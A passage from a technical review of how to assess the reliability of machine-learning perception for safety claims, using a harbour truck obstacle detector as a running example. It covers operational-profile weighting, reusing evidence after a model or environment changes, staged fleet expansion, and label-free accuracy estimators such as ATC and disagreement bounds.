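For all three synthetic datasets, the published upper bound equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the value in the "variance" column, but the formula requires the square root of the variance. Taking the square root of the listed variance of 0.000004 raises the bound for the Siemens example from 0.490% to 0.88%. The other two bounds would be 1.56% and 0.80%, so only the dense dataset's bound would exceed its test error.

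The mistake is probably in the column heading rather than the bound. With every cell weighted equally, the Siemens classifier's failure rate is 0.298%, equivalent to about 186 cells where it always fails. For the variance to be 0.000004, the error in a typical failing cell's frequency would have to be more than five times that frequency. If the column contains standard deviations, the error is only about 1% of the frequency.

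The assumption of independent errors doesn't explain the gap to the test error either. The errors can't be strictly independent, because the frequencies must add up to one and neighbouring cells share the same density estimate. But even if the errors of all 186 cells were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation would be about 14 times larger and the bound would still be only 0.50%. The bound is too low because it leaves out the chance that the labels are wrong, so an assessor who used it to support a prior confidence would start out far too optimistic.

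### What the image estimates measure

The image estimates depend heavily on the weights. With equal weights, the estimated failure rate of the ordinary MNIST model is higher than its test error of 2.35%. The density weights reduce the estimate by a factor of at least 50, to 0.047%.

Part of that drop is probably an artefact. The paper assumes that the collected images already follow the operational profile, so weighting them by density counts each frequency twice. If the harbour team had a log that matched the winter mix and weighted each image by its condition's share of that log, wet nights would make up 8% of the weighted total instead of 15%, and the estimated miss rate would be 0.33% instead of 0.48%.

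Using training images also lowers the MNIST figure. The estimate uses 70,000 boxes, the same number as the images in the collection. The model trained on 60,000 of those images and misclassifies only 0.51% of them.

For the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, the estimate is almost four times the test error. The altered copies contain random noise of up to 0.1 at every pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and rebuilding images from short codes probably blurs them too. Most of these copies would never come from a camera that produces clean images. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training has a clearly lower test error, but adversarial training has a lower estimated pmi. The better choice depends on how noisy the team's images really are.

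The paper also applies the method to a simulated underwater vehicle whose object detector recognises six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel. It shows the results only as curves. The profile was fairly flat, so the weighted and unweighted estimates were similar. Adversarial training lowered both estimates, but it also reduced the detector's accuracy score on test images from 0.917 to 0.854. For a real ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs, adversarial training reduced the score from 0.988 to 0.801, and the paper warns that such a large loss may make the model less reliable overall.

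These estimates cover only one part of an obstacle detector's job, which is naming an object correctly in the frame where it first comes into view. The paper leaves locating the object, detecting it in time and tracking it to future work. It also discards images with more than one object before measuring the gap between classes, which would remove many ordinary harbour scenes.

Another case study shows that the image version doesn't estimate a pmi in the strict sense. CORONET predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients, using 11 inputs. The estimated pmi rises as the boxes get larger, but a true failure rate can't depend on the box size the assessor chooses. Boxes around logged inputs don't fill the input space, so a larger box only adds more noise to the same patients' data. In the paper, the estimate agreed with one from 100,000 simple random samples. This supports the sampling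 method, but it can't confirm the labels, because an altered patient record has no known outcome of its own.

### Why random noise is not fog

Fog is harder to cover than small random changes to a clear image because it mixes every pixel with the same grey. If a black container has a brightness of 0.05 and the fog 0.8, fog that removes 30% of the contrast raises the container's brightness to 0.275. That change of 0.225 is almost four times the 0.06 that the boxes in the underwater study allow. For this container, a box of that size covers only fog that removes up to 8% of the contrast.

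The random copies would practically never include even light fog. The method changes each pixel independently, so about half get brighter and half darker, whereas fog brightens all the dark pixels together. A model could therefore have a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁹ in a box and still fail every time in light fog. The paper notes that real variation within a cell, such as a change of lighting, may not be evenly spread.

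Fog also brings the classes closer together. If a scene with an obstacle and the same scene without it differ by at most 0.2 at any pixel in clear weather, fog that removes 60% of the contrast reduces that maximum to 0.08. A box that reaches 0.1 in every direction could then contain both scenes, and its single label would be wrong for one of them. The gap between classes has to be measured again for each condition, and dense fog may leave no usable gap.

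A new camera can cause similar problems by changing the sharpness, colour and noise of every image, which moves each one out of its old box and into a region with no labelled data. Foggy images and images from the new camera then need their own logged examples.

Where the physical change is well understood, the team can vary it directly. For example, it could render fog of different densities onto clear images and find the density at which the detector begins to miss obstacles. If the detector starts to fail when fog removes half the contrast, and 10% of foggy encounters in the visibility records are worse than that, the estimated miss rate in fog is about 10%. This estimate depends on the distribution of fog density, which the team can check against the weather archive, and on how closely the rendered fog resembles real fog, which it can check with a small number of real foggy images.

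### Searching for failures that will occur in use

Robustness tests often search for *adversarial examples*, which are slightly altered inputs that the model gets wrong. Most of them would never arise in a harbour, so fixing them does little for the failure rate. In 2021 Zhao and colleagues proposed looking instead for *operational adversarial examples*, which the system has a relatively high chance of meeting in use. A photograph of a horse on the quay can look natural but still not qualify, because the truck is very unlikely to meet one. The definition also excludes deliberate attacks, because an attacker's behaviour is hard to describe with a probability distribution.

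In the proposed method, the team learns the operational profile and builds a dataset that follows it. It picks starting images that are both common and likely to cause trouble, then searches around each one for failures. The search uses the gradient of the model's error to find pixel changes that make a mistake more likely, and a measure of naturalness keeps the altered images plausible. That measure stands in for the operational profile inside a cell. The team retrains the model on the failures it finds, estimates the pmi again, and repeats the process until the estimate is low enough.

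The search uses the gradient because random tests that follow the profile are inefficient at finding faults. The two-page paper gives no experimental results, so it doesn't show whether the loop lowers the failure rate faster than ordinary testing.

If the team decides when to stop by estimating the pmi around the same images it used for the search and the retraining, the estimate will fall even if the model has learned only those images. The team should instead estimate the pmi on whole shifts of operational data set aside from both the search and the retraining. If it reuses these shifts after every round and stops as soon as the result is good enough, the final figure will still be too optimistic, so it should make the last estimate on data it has not used for any earlier decision.

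## Reusing evidence after the environment or the model changes

Suppose the harbour detector had no misses in its winter encounters, and then spring arrives or the developers release a retrained version. The team now has to assess something slightly different from what it tested.

### Discarding the old record or counting it in full

IEC 61508 accepts evidence from past operation only if the system and its conditions of use were identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) argue in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that this is too strict, because a small change makes old evidence a little less relevant but rarely worthless. Discarding it does the most harm where the required failure rates are so low that evidence is always scarce.

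Counting the old record in full can be worse. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new rocket would not place greater demands on it, and the first Ariane 5 was lost.

Some regulators judge a new or changed system by comparing it with an existing one. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires that a change leave safety at least equivalent. These rules don't specify how much weight the existing system's record should carry when the judgement of equivalence is uncertain.

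### "No worse than" as a statement about two unknowns

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, treat the old and new pfds as two unknown quantities with a joint prior, which is a probability distribution over pairs of values. The judgement that the new system is no worse than the existing one becomes a constraint on that prior:

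P(new pfd ≤ old pfd) = φ

The assessor adds whatever they can justify about the old system. Conservative Bayesian inference then searches for the least favourable joint prior, as it does for a single pfd. The same mathematics should also cover one system in two environments.

Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the old system's pfd is at most 0.1% and 90% confident that the new system is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, its worst-case mean pfd is 11%, because the assessor's doubts allow for a system that always fails. A thousand failure-free tests reduce this to 0.104%. No number of tests can reduce it below 0.1%, because the worst-case prior puts the old system's pfd at exactly 0.1% and the new system's at the same value. Going lower requires a further belief. For example, if the assessor also thinks there is a 50% chance that the old system has no faults, 10,000 failure-free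 tests reduce the worst-case mean to 0.0037%.

Littlewood and colleagues also found that using the old system's pfd distribution as the prior for the new system can be optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, the old distribution has an average of 0.1%. After 10,000 failure-free tests of the new system, this prior gives an average pfd of 0.0083%, but the worst case consistent with the assessor's certainty is 0.0138%. The old distribution puts much of its probability on pfds so high that the tests soon rule them out. A new system that is only slightly better could have a pfd low enough to pass the tests but still worryingly high.

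### What the old tests add

Salako and colleagues extended the approach to failure-free tests of both systems and to a claim that the new pfd is at most b. The assessor has confidence θ that each pfd is at most ε, and confidence φ, higher than θ, that the new system is no worse. Let L(x, y) be the chance that n_A old tests and n_B new tests all succeed if the old pfd is x and the new one is y:

L(x, y) = (1 − x)^(n_A) · (1 − y)^(n_B)

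If l is the lowest pfd the assessor considers possible, the posterior confidence in the claim is at least

(φ + θ − 1)·L(ε, ε) / [(φ + θ − 1)·L(ε, ε) + (1 − φ)·L(l, b) + (φ − θ)·L(b, b)]

Their main example is an autonomous vehicle that has driven in one city and will now drive in another. The company is 90% confident that the rate of fatal events is at most one in 10 billion miles in each city, and wants 95% confidence in one in 100 million. With φ = 95%, the worst prior has four points:

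| Probability | Old city | New city |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | Meets the goal exactly | Meets the goal exactly |
| 5% | As safe as anyone thinks possible | Just fails the claim |
| 5% | Just fails the claim | Just fails the claim |
| 5% | Fails on every mile | Meets the goal exactly |

The company needs 75.5 million fatality-free miles in the new city if it doesn't use the old city's record. By the formula, 460 million fatality-free miles in the old city reduce this requirement to about 17 million. A single fatality-free mile in the old city raises it from 75.5 million to about 81 million, because that mile rules out the prior's last row, which was favourable to the new city. With 7.55 billion such miles, the requirement is 87 million, because such a good record makes the second row increasingly probable.

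Hardly anyone believes that a vehicle must be inadequate in one city because it was superb in another. Salako and colleagues agree that readers should object to this conclusion, but point out that none of the stated beliefs rules it out. An assessor who finds it absurd has to identify the evidence against it and add that to the constraints. For example, the assessor could add the stronger belief that the chance of improvement is about the same whether the old system was good or bad. Adding an independent safety monitor to the old system could justify this belief, since the new system should then fail only where the old one did.

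*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) extended these results to vehicles that change over time. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, later work added prior confidence that the system has no faults, so that data from before the change can improve claims when data from after it are scarce.

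### From winter to summer

In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied the argument to a car driven in one city, first in autumn and winter and then in spring and summer. Their assessor is 80% confident that the pfd per driving scenario is at most 0.01% in each season (θ = 0.8), and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter (φ = 0.9). The claim is a summer pfd of at most 0.1%. They base the 90% on the lower share of adverse scenarios in summer, but that supports only the direction of the change, so the figure itself remains a judgement.

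They report that, with 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the lowest possible confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899, and that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. They omit the proof and refer to the earlier papers for a similar one.

The 0.844 can't be the lowest possible confidence, because the following prior meets every constraint and gives less:

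| Probability | Winter pfd | Summer pfd | Chance of passing 200 summer scenarios | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.9802 | 0.7842 |
| 10% | 0.2% | Just above 0.1% | 0.8186 | 0.0819 |
| 10% | 0.05% | Just above 0.1% | 0.8186 | 0.0819 |

The winter pfd is at most 0.01% with probability 80%, and so is the summer pfd. Summer is no worse than winter in the first two rows, which add up to 90%. Only the first row satisfies the claim, so the posterior confidence is

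0.7842 / (0.7842 + 0.0819 + 0.0819) = 0.827

This is also what the single-pfd formula gives, as it should, since a belief about winter can't help if the car has no winter record. For 1,000 winter scenarios, the 2021 formula gives 0.847 instead of 0.899, if the assessor sets no lower limit on the pfd. With 200 summer scenarios, the formula gives:

| Failure-free winter scenarios | Lowest confidence |
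|---|---|
| 0 | 0.827 |
| 1 | 0.807 |
| 380 | 0.827 |
| 1,000 | 0.847 |
| 2,200 | 0.858 (the maximum) |
| 10,000 | 0.755 |

No amount of winter evidence can therefore raise confidence to the reported 0.899, and as that evidence accumulates, confidence eventually falls rather than levelling off as the paper describes. An assessor who relied on the paper for 0.844 would stop after 200 summer scenarios, but reaching that confidence takes about 335. The paper's exchange rate of 120 summer scenarios for 1,000 winter ones errs on the safe side, since the formula gives about 160. But it is inconsistent with the other two figures, because raising confidence from 0.844 to 0.899 with summer scenarios alone would take about 550 of them. Assessors can use the constraints, but they can't rely on the numbers until a proof or corrected figures appear.

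### Earning wider operation step by step

Developers often start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, work out how much confidence this can justify. They ask how likely the fleet is to get through a stated amount of further operation without a mishap, rather than trying to bound the pfd.

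In the simplest version, the assessor has a prior probability P that the system has no dangerous design faults at all. Suppose it has operated without a mishap and will now operate k times as much again. Let u be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the past operation. The probability of no mishap in the next stage is then

[P + (1 − P)·u^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P)·u]

The assessor doesn't know u, so the conservative answer is the lowest value over all u between 0 and 1. This minimum lies between the extremes because the clean record has already ruled out a faulty system when u is near 0, and the faults are too rare to matter soon when u is near 1. For P = 90% and k = 5, the minimum is 94%, at u of about 0.69. For P = 92% and the same k, it is just over 95%.

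Two months of clean operation with a fixed fleet therefore support the next ten months, and a clean year supports the next five years. If the fleet grows at a constant rate, the future period contains more driving per month, so the multiplier in calendar time falls to √(k + 1) − 1. For k = 5, a clean year then supports about another year and a half. A sudden expansion shortens the supported period further. In one of their examples, doubling production after five years cuts it from 7.2 years to 5.8.

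Suppose every harbour truck has the laser scanner and simple stopping program, and the team is 92% confident that together they have no dangerous faults. It could then plan as follows, with at least 95% confidence in each later stage if the earlier ones were clean:

| Stage | Fleet and duration | Truck-months so far | Further truck-months supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 4 trucks for 2 months | 8 | 40 |
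| Extension | 16 trucks for 2.5 months | 48 | 240 |
| Full fleet | 40 trucks for 6 months | 288 | 1,440, or 3 more years |

The pilot starts with only the 92% confidence. A team with 50% confidence could claim only a fifth as much future operation as it has already completed, so the same pilot would support the four trucks for only another 12 days.

The schedule works only if the trucks keep doing the same work in the same conditions. A daytime pilot doesn't support night work, however many months it ran without a mishap. A single mishap also destroys the confidence, because it proves that the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when a sufficiently safe vehicle should have no mishaps, but inadequate for a large fleet that drives so much that some are inevitable.

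For systems that are unlikely to be fault-free, such as the camera-based detector, Bishop and colleagues allow a very small pfd instead of zero, as long as it adds negligible risk over the next stage. A miss rate of 0.01% is not small enough. Even if a team were certain of that rate, it could be 95% confident of no misses for only about 510 encounters, or about 130 hours of driving by one truck at four encounters an hour.

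### When the developers retrain the detector

Bishop and colleagues suggest that if a change demonstrably doesn't reduce safety, counting the old version's record as the new one's can only err towards pessimism. This is correct while the new version has no record of its own. Once the new version has also passed tests, treating the two as one system can be too optimistic, a problem that Littlewood and colleagues describe.

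The larger difficulty is showing that the new version is no worse. In conventional software, an engineer can often change a few lines and argue that the rest behaves as before. Retraining a network can change any of its weights, and therefore its output for any image. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a learned system may make its pfd go up and down without a clear downward trend.

Salako and colleagues would limit φ, the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, by how often similar fixes have made things worse. For the harbour claim, the team starts with 90% confidence (θ) that the failure probability per encounter is at most 0.01%, and needs 830 failure-free encounters if it ignores the old version. With φ = 95%, about 2,200 failure-free encounters with the old version reduce this to roughly 485. If three of the last 20 releases were worse than their predecessors,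 φ is 85%. Because this is below θ, the old version's record never helps in the worst case, and the team needs at least 960 failure-free encounters.

Similar average accuracy is weak evidence that the new version is no worse. Suppose retraining halves the original detector's miss rate on dry days, wet days and dry nights, to 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.2%, but raises it on wet nights from 2% to 4.5%. The average miss rate is still 0.21% under the developers' mix, but it rises from 0.48% to 0.77% under the winter mix. Adversarial training of the underwater detector involved a similar trade-off between noisy and clean images.

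The old and new versions may miss different obstacles even if their miss rates are equal in every condition. If each fails in six of the same 3,000 encounters, the new version may fail in the same six or in six others. In the second case, evidence of how the old version handled particular scenes, such as a black container under one lamp, no longer applies to the new one, although the pfd under that mix of conditions has not changed.

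The team can look for such *regressions*, which are encounters that the old version handled and the new one misses. If r is the probability of a regression on a random encounter, the new miss rate is at most the old one plus r. To bound r, the team replays the old version's logged detections through the new version. People need to check only the detections that the new version drops, because an obstacle that both versions detect is not a regression. A log triggered by the old detector is enough, because the misses it leaves out can't be regressions.

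Suppose the new version drops 60 of 30,000 independent detections, and all 60 were false alarms. If a sample check shows that nearly all the others were real obstacles, r is at most about 0.01% at 95% confidence. The old version has a bound of 0.1%, also at 95% confidence, from 3,000 clean encounters. Adding the two gives a bound of 0.11% for the new version, but at only 90% confidence, because either of the two bounds could be wrong.

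This works only if the logged encounters follow the profile that the claim covers. As with estimates of the pmi after retraining, the encounters must also come from shifts that the team did not use for training or for choosing between candidate versions.

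## Estimating accuracy in operation without labels

The harbour truck can log 100,000 camera scenes in a few weeks, but someone has to check each scene to decide whether the detector got it right. Several methods are meant to estimate accuracy from the unlabelled scenes alone. For these methods, we treat one logged scene as a demand. The detector marks each scene as "obstacle" or "clear", so the pmi includes both misses and false alarms.

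### One log, several possible error rates

Suppose 20% of the scenes in the developers' labelled tests contained an obstacle. The detector flagged 90% of those scenes and 5% of the clear ones, so it flagged 22% of all scenes and was wrong on 6%. In winter it flags 39%. At least three explanations fit that number:

| What changed in winter | Scenes with an obstacle | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles became more common, but each class looks as before (label shift) | 40% | 7.0% |
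| Scenes of the kind the detector flags became more common, but the same share of them contain obstacles (covariate shift) | 33% | 8.7% |
| Obstacles are as common as before, but rain on the lens causes false alarms | 20% | 23.0% |

Unlabeled images from operation can show that it rained, but not how often a detector was wrong. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the assessor knows the exact distribution of the operational inputs and still can't tell label shift from covariate shift, although the two imply different error rates for every classifier. Garg and colleagues also prove that, without restrictions on the classifier, an assessor can work out its accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible relation between inputs and correct labels.

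Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 that learning a classifier for new conditions from labelled old data and unlabelled new data can fail, even if the correct label for each input never changes and the two sets of inputs look similar by a standard measure. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) restates the theorem, in which, with high probability, the learned classifier is wrong more than half the time. Garg and colleagues' proof extends the difficulty from learning a classifier to measuring its accuracy.

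*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that inputs absent from the labelled data could have any label. If the developers never tested a detector in snow, their data are consistent with it being always right in snow or always wrong. Every method that estimates accuracy without labels therefore has to assume that something stayed the same between the labelled data and operation.

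### Correcting for a new class mix

Label-shift correction assumes that scenes with obstacles look the same as before, and so do clear scenes. The detector's rates of 90% and 5% then still hold in winter, and the share of scenes with obstacles is

(flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (39 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 40%

The error rate is then 40% × 10% + 60% × 5% = 7%. With more classes, the same calculation uses the *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows that this works even for inaccurate and badly calibrated classifiers, as long as the matrix is invertible, which for two classes means that the detection and false-alarm rates differ. If these rates were 30% and 20%, an error of one percentage point in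 the flagged share would change the estimated share of obstacles by ten points.

The correction is wrong if the classifier has become worse within a class. This happens in the rain example, and it happened in practice with the satellite classifier that searches for ocean waves.

### Reading errors from the model's confidence

A classifier's *confidence* is the largest of the probabilities it computes from its raw scores. The simplest estimator, *average confidence*, estimates accuracy as the mean confidence on the operational log. This works if the model is calibrated on that log, so that it is right on 90% of the scenes where its confidence is 90%.

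Neural networks' confidence scores are usually too high. *Temperature scaling* corrects this by dividing the raw scores by a constant. Developers can choose the constant so that average confidence equals accuracy on a labelled validation set. With two classes, a gap of 4.6 between the raw scores gives 99% confidence, and dividing the scores by 2 reduces it to 91%.

Suppose the harbour detector has calibrated confidences at only three levels:

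| Confidence | Validation scenes | Errors among them | Winter scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 8 | 600 |
| 90% | 160 | 16 | 280 |
| 60% | 40 | 16 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 1,000 |

Average confidence predicts 6 + 28 + 48 = 82 errors among the winter scenes, or 8.2%.

*Difference of confidences* assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does, and it doesn't require the model to be calibrated. If the uncalibrated detector had an average confidence of 98.5% on the validation scenes and 95% on the winter scenes, the 3.5-point drop would be added to the validation error rate of 4.0%, giving an estimate of 7.5%. Average confidence alone would give 5%. Guillory and colleagues introduced the method in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) after finding that average confidence overestimated accuracy, but that its change between datasets was a useful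 guide to the change in accuracy.

*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed, has three steps:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled validation data, here 4.0%.
2. Find the threshold that the same share of validation scenes falls below. Here it lies between 60% and 90% confidence, because 40 of the 1,000 scenes are at 60%.
3. Use the share of operational scenes below the threshold as the estimated error rate, here 12.0%.

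In the validation data, the detector is wrong on only 16 of the 40 scenes below the threshold, and its other 24 errors lie above it. ATC's estimate is correct only if there are still as many errors above the threshold as correct answers below it. In this example, ATC and average confidence can't both be right. If the detector is still right 99%, 90% and 60% of the time at the three confidence levels, the error rate is 8.2% and ATC is too pessimistic. Shifts often make models less accurate at each confidence level, which may be why ATC does better than average confidence on many benchmarks.

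Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, analyse why average confidence overstates the accuracy of radar detectors, and attribute it to a mismatch between the predicted and true class mixes. Their method instead estimates accuracy from how far the detector's output probabilities are from the class mix in the training data. They report that it consistently beat earlier methods on measured radar data. But if the training data had 20% targets and operation has 40%, the method would estimate a 20% error rate even for a perfect detector, because the detector's outputs would be 20 points away from the training mix.

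### Agreement between models

Another approach is to train two models on the same data with different random starting points and use the rate at which they disagree on unlabelled inputs as the estimated error rate. With two classes, the models disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If each model is wrong on a fraction e of the inputs and both are wrong on a fraction b, they disagree on a fraction 2(e − b). This equals e only if the models have half of their errors in common.

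Suppose each of the two models is wrong on 10% of winter scenes. If they share half of those errors, they disagree on 10% of scenes, and the disagreement rate correctly estimates the error rate. If they share nine tenths, they disagree on only 2%, and the estimate is too low. Zang and colleagues warn that models with the same architecture and training data may share many errors under a shift. For example, if the harbour's training images contain no black containers on wet asphalt, both models may miss them.

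In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Baek and colleagues use many models instead of two. They found that models' accuracy on shifted data tends to lie on a straight line when plotted against their accuracy on the original data. Agreement between pairs of models, plotted the same way, lies on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so the assessor can fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy on the shifted data.

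In a simplified example, one pair of models agrees on 97% of validation scenes and 91% of winter scenes, and another pair agrees on 95% and 85%. Each point of agreement lost on the validation set corresponds to three points lost in winter. If accuracy follows the same line, a detector with 96% validation accuracy should have about 88% accuracy in winter. The assessor can check without labels whether other pairs fall on the line, but needs labels to check whether accuracy does. Baek and colleagues don't claim that the pattern always holds.

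### A critic trained to disagree

The methods so far produce a best guess. A more cautious approach, which Rosenfeld and Garg introduced in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023), looks for an upper bound. The assessor trains a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the detector on the original data and disagree with it as often as possible on the operational data. The critic stands in for the worst plausible set of correct labels. With n_S labelled original scenes and n_T unlabelled operational ones, the bound on the operational error rate is

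original error + (disagreement in operation − disagreement on original data) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2·n_S·n_T)]

The last term allows for sampling error, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails because of it.

Suppose the detector's error rate is 4% on 10,000 validation scenes. The critic disagrees with the detector on 1% of those scenes and on 14% of 10,000 winter scenes. With δ = 1%, the upper bound on the detector's error rate in winter is 4 + (14 − 1) + 3.4 = 20.4%.

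The guarantee is only "almost" provable because it assumes that the critic's disagreement with the detector rises by at least as much as the correct labels' disagreement with it. This is plausible if the labels aren't chosen to make the detector fail. But the critic often uses the detector's own internal features, so it can share the detector's blind spots.

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, point out that when scenes are common in both the original and operational datasets, training pushes the critic to agree and disagree on them at once, which can make it more pessimistic than necessary. They train another classifier to tell original from operational scenes and reduce the pressure to disagree on operational scenes that look like original ones.

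### How large the errors are

Garg and colleagues found that ATC was two to four times more accurate than earlier methods in most of their tests. Later comparisons show that it can be very accurate but can also fail badly. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on images, text and graphs. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy.

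| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC | COT | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs collected again | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs collected again | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Amazon reviews with a different mix of subgroups | 3.7 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Handwritten digits in a changed style | 13.3 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
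| Network of research papers over time | 9.1 | 3.7 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 1.3 |
| Office objects in a different image source | 38.7 | 34.5 | 41.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |

Confidence optimal transport (COT) measures the shift in the model's output probabilities with a form of the Wasserstein distance. ALSA, Liu and colleagues' own method, learns from validation data which regions of the raw scores tend to contain correct answers. ATC is the best method in the first row and the worst in the last two, and an assessor without labels can't easily tell which of these cases the harbour's winter resembles.

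It also matters whether a method overestimates or underestimates accuracy. Mishra and Liu compared methods on a range of shifts, mostly in image datasets. For ordinarily trained models, ATC's average error was 6.6 points, and it overstated accuracy in 71% of cases, compared with about half for an unbiased method. The original critic bound, using only the model's raw scores, was 15.3 points from the true accuracy on average but held in 99% of cases. Mishra and Liu's version reduced the gap to 11.9 points and held in 93%.

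The bounds held less often for models trained to represent the original and operational data similarly. The original bound held in only 75% of those cases and the newer one in 73%, although both used δ = 1%. Such training can remove information that would reveal a difference between the datasets.

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) tested methods for estimating accuracy on 197 shifts in three image-classification tasks. The average error of the estimates was 7.3 points for temperature-scaled confidence, 10.4 for difference of confidences and 4.4 for average thresholded confidence (ATC). Fitting a separate ATC threshold for each predicted class reduced its error to 3.5 points. A combination of several methods had an error of 3.1 points, but they chose a different combination for each task and metric, so the error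 might be higher on a new task.

For the harbour truck, the important quantity is *sensitivity*, or recall. It is harder to estimate than accuracy because the assessor doesn't know which scenes contain obstacles. The estimates of sensitivity from Li and colleagues' combined method were off by 15.8 points on average.

### Confident errors, misleading cues and new objects

Suppose 50 of the 600 winter scenes at 99% confidence show black containers that the detector marks as clear. These errors raise the true error rate by up to five percentage points, but the estimates don't change because they depend only on the confidence levels. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) observes that most estimators rely entirely on evidence from the model they evaluate, which becomes less reliable under a shift. It proposes adding guidance from a general-purpose model,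 which helps here only if that model recognises the containers.

A model may also rely on a *spurious feature*, a cue that happened to accompany the correct answer in training. Suppose most obstacles in the training images carried a hazard lamp, and the detector finds every obstacle with a lamp but misses 20% of those without one. Among scenes with obstacles, if 10% of the validation scenes have no lamp, the miss rate is 2%, and ATC sets its threshold so that 2% of scenes fall below it. If all of these low-confidence scenes have no lamp, ATC still estimates the miss rate correctly in a winter when 40% of obstacles have no lamp, because both the misses and the low-confidence scenes rise to 8%.

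Garg and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a simple linear classifier. In their simulation, ATC tracked the true accuracy while the other methods failed. The result depends on the genuine features keeping their distribution. Suppose winter obstacles are also darker. Among obstacles without a lamp, the detector might miss half but have low confidence in only 20%. The overall miss rate would then be 20%, but ATC would estimate 8%.

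Accuracy estimates have larger errors on new kinds of object. Garg and colleagues tested models on image collections that group detailed categories into broad classes, including categories missing from training. On a set of 17 classes of living things, ATC's average error rose from 4.2 points for familiar categories to 11.4 for new ones, and the error for difference of confidences rose from 10.1 to 25.7. The models could still give the right answer in these tests because each new category belonged to a known class. If an object belongs to none of the model's classes, every answer is wrong, whatever the confidence.

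Accuracy is hard to estimate on rare classes even when the model was trained on them. Li and colleagues trained a model on ten classes with very unequal numbers of images, then tested it only on the two rarest. The standard estimators were wrong by 27 points on average, and fitting them separately for each class reduced the average error only to 21.7 points.

The fitted values are also specific to one version of a model. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, note that developers have to choose a new ATC threshold for every new model. They propose an estimator that learns from many earlier models how shifts affect accuracy. The harbour team needs at least a new threshold for a retrained detector, even if the detector's average accuracy is the same.

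### Why one or two points is too much

The smallest average error in Liu and colleagues' tests of ATC was 0.75 percentage points. An estimate that close is useful for a classifier with 80% accuracy, but it is too coarse to support a claim of at most 0.1% failures. An estimator with that much error can't distinguish a detector that fails once in a thousand scenes from one that fails eight times as often.

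These methods might have smaller estimation errors on very accurate models. But if the true error rate is 0.1%, a model makes about three errors on a validation set of 3,000 scenes, so the ATC threshold depends on the three or so scenes with the lowest confidence. There is also a 5% chance that the model makes no errors on the set. ATC would then put its threshold below the confidence of every validation scene, and its estimated error rate would stay near zero unless winter scenes had even lower confidence.

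To trust an average confidence of 99.9%, the team also has to know that the detector is right 99.9% of the time on such scenes in winter. Showing this at 95% statistical confidence takes about 3,000 labelled winter scenes with no detector errors, as many as testing the claim directly.

The critic bound is also too loose. With δ = 1% and equal numbers of original and operational scenes, reducing the sampling term alone to 0.1 points requires about 11.5 million scenes in each set, and the original scenes must be labelled.

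### Choosing which scenes to label

When a shift is severe, Li and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample from the new conditions to check the calibration and correct it if necessary. The harbour team can choose that sample more efficiently than by drawing scenes at random.

*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, which found confidence a poor guide when a model fits the operational data badly, is one example of such a method. Guerriero and colleagues proposed another in 2021. It gives scenes that probably contain errors, such as those with low confidence, a higher chance of selection, and so finds more failures to study. If the team selects scene i with probability π_i and f_i is 1 for an error, the error rate across a log of N scenes is estimated by

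(1/N) · Σ f_i/π_i

with the sum over the labelled scenes. Dividing by π_i corrects for the uneven selection, provided that every scene has some chance of selection.

*Active testing*, which Kossen and colleagues proposed in 2021, changes how it selects scenes as labels arrive. A second model predicts the detector's loss on each unlabelled scene, and scenes with higher predicted loss are more likely to be labelled next. The estimate again needs weights to correct for this uneven sampling.

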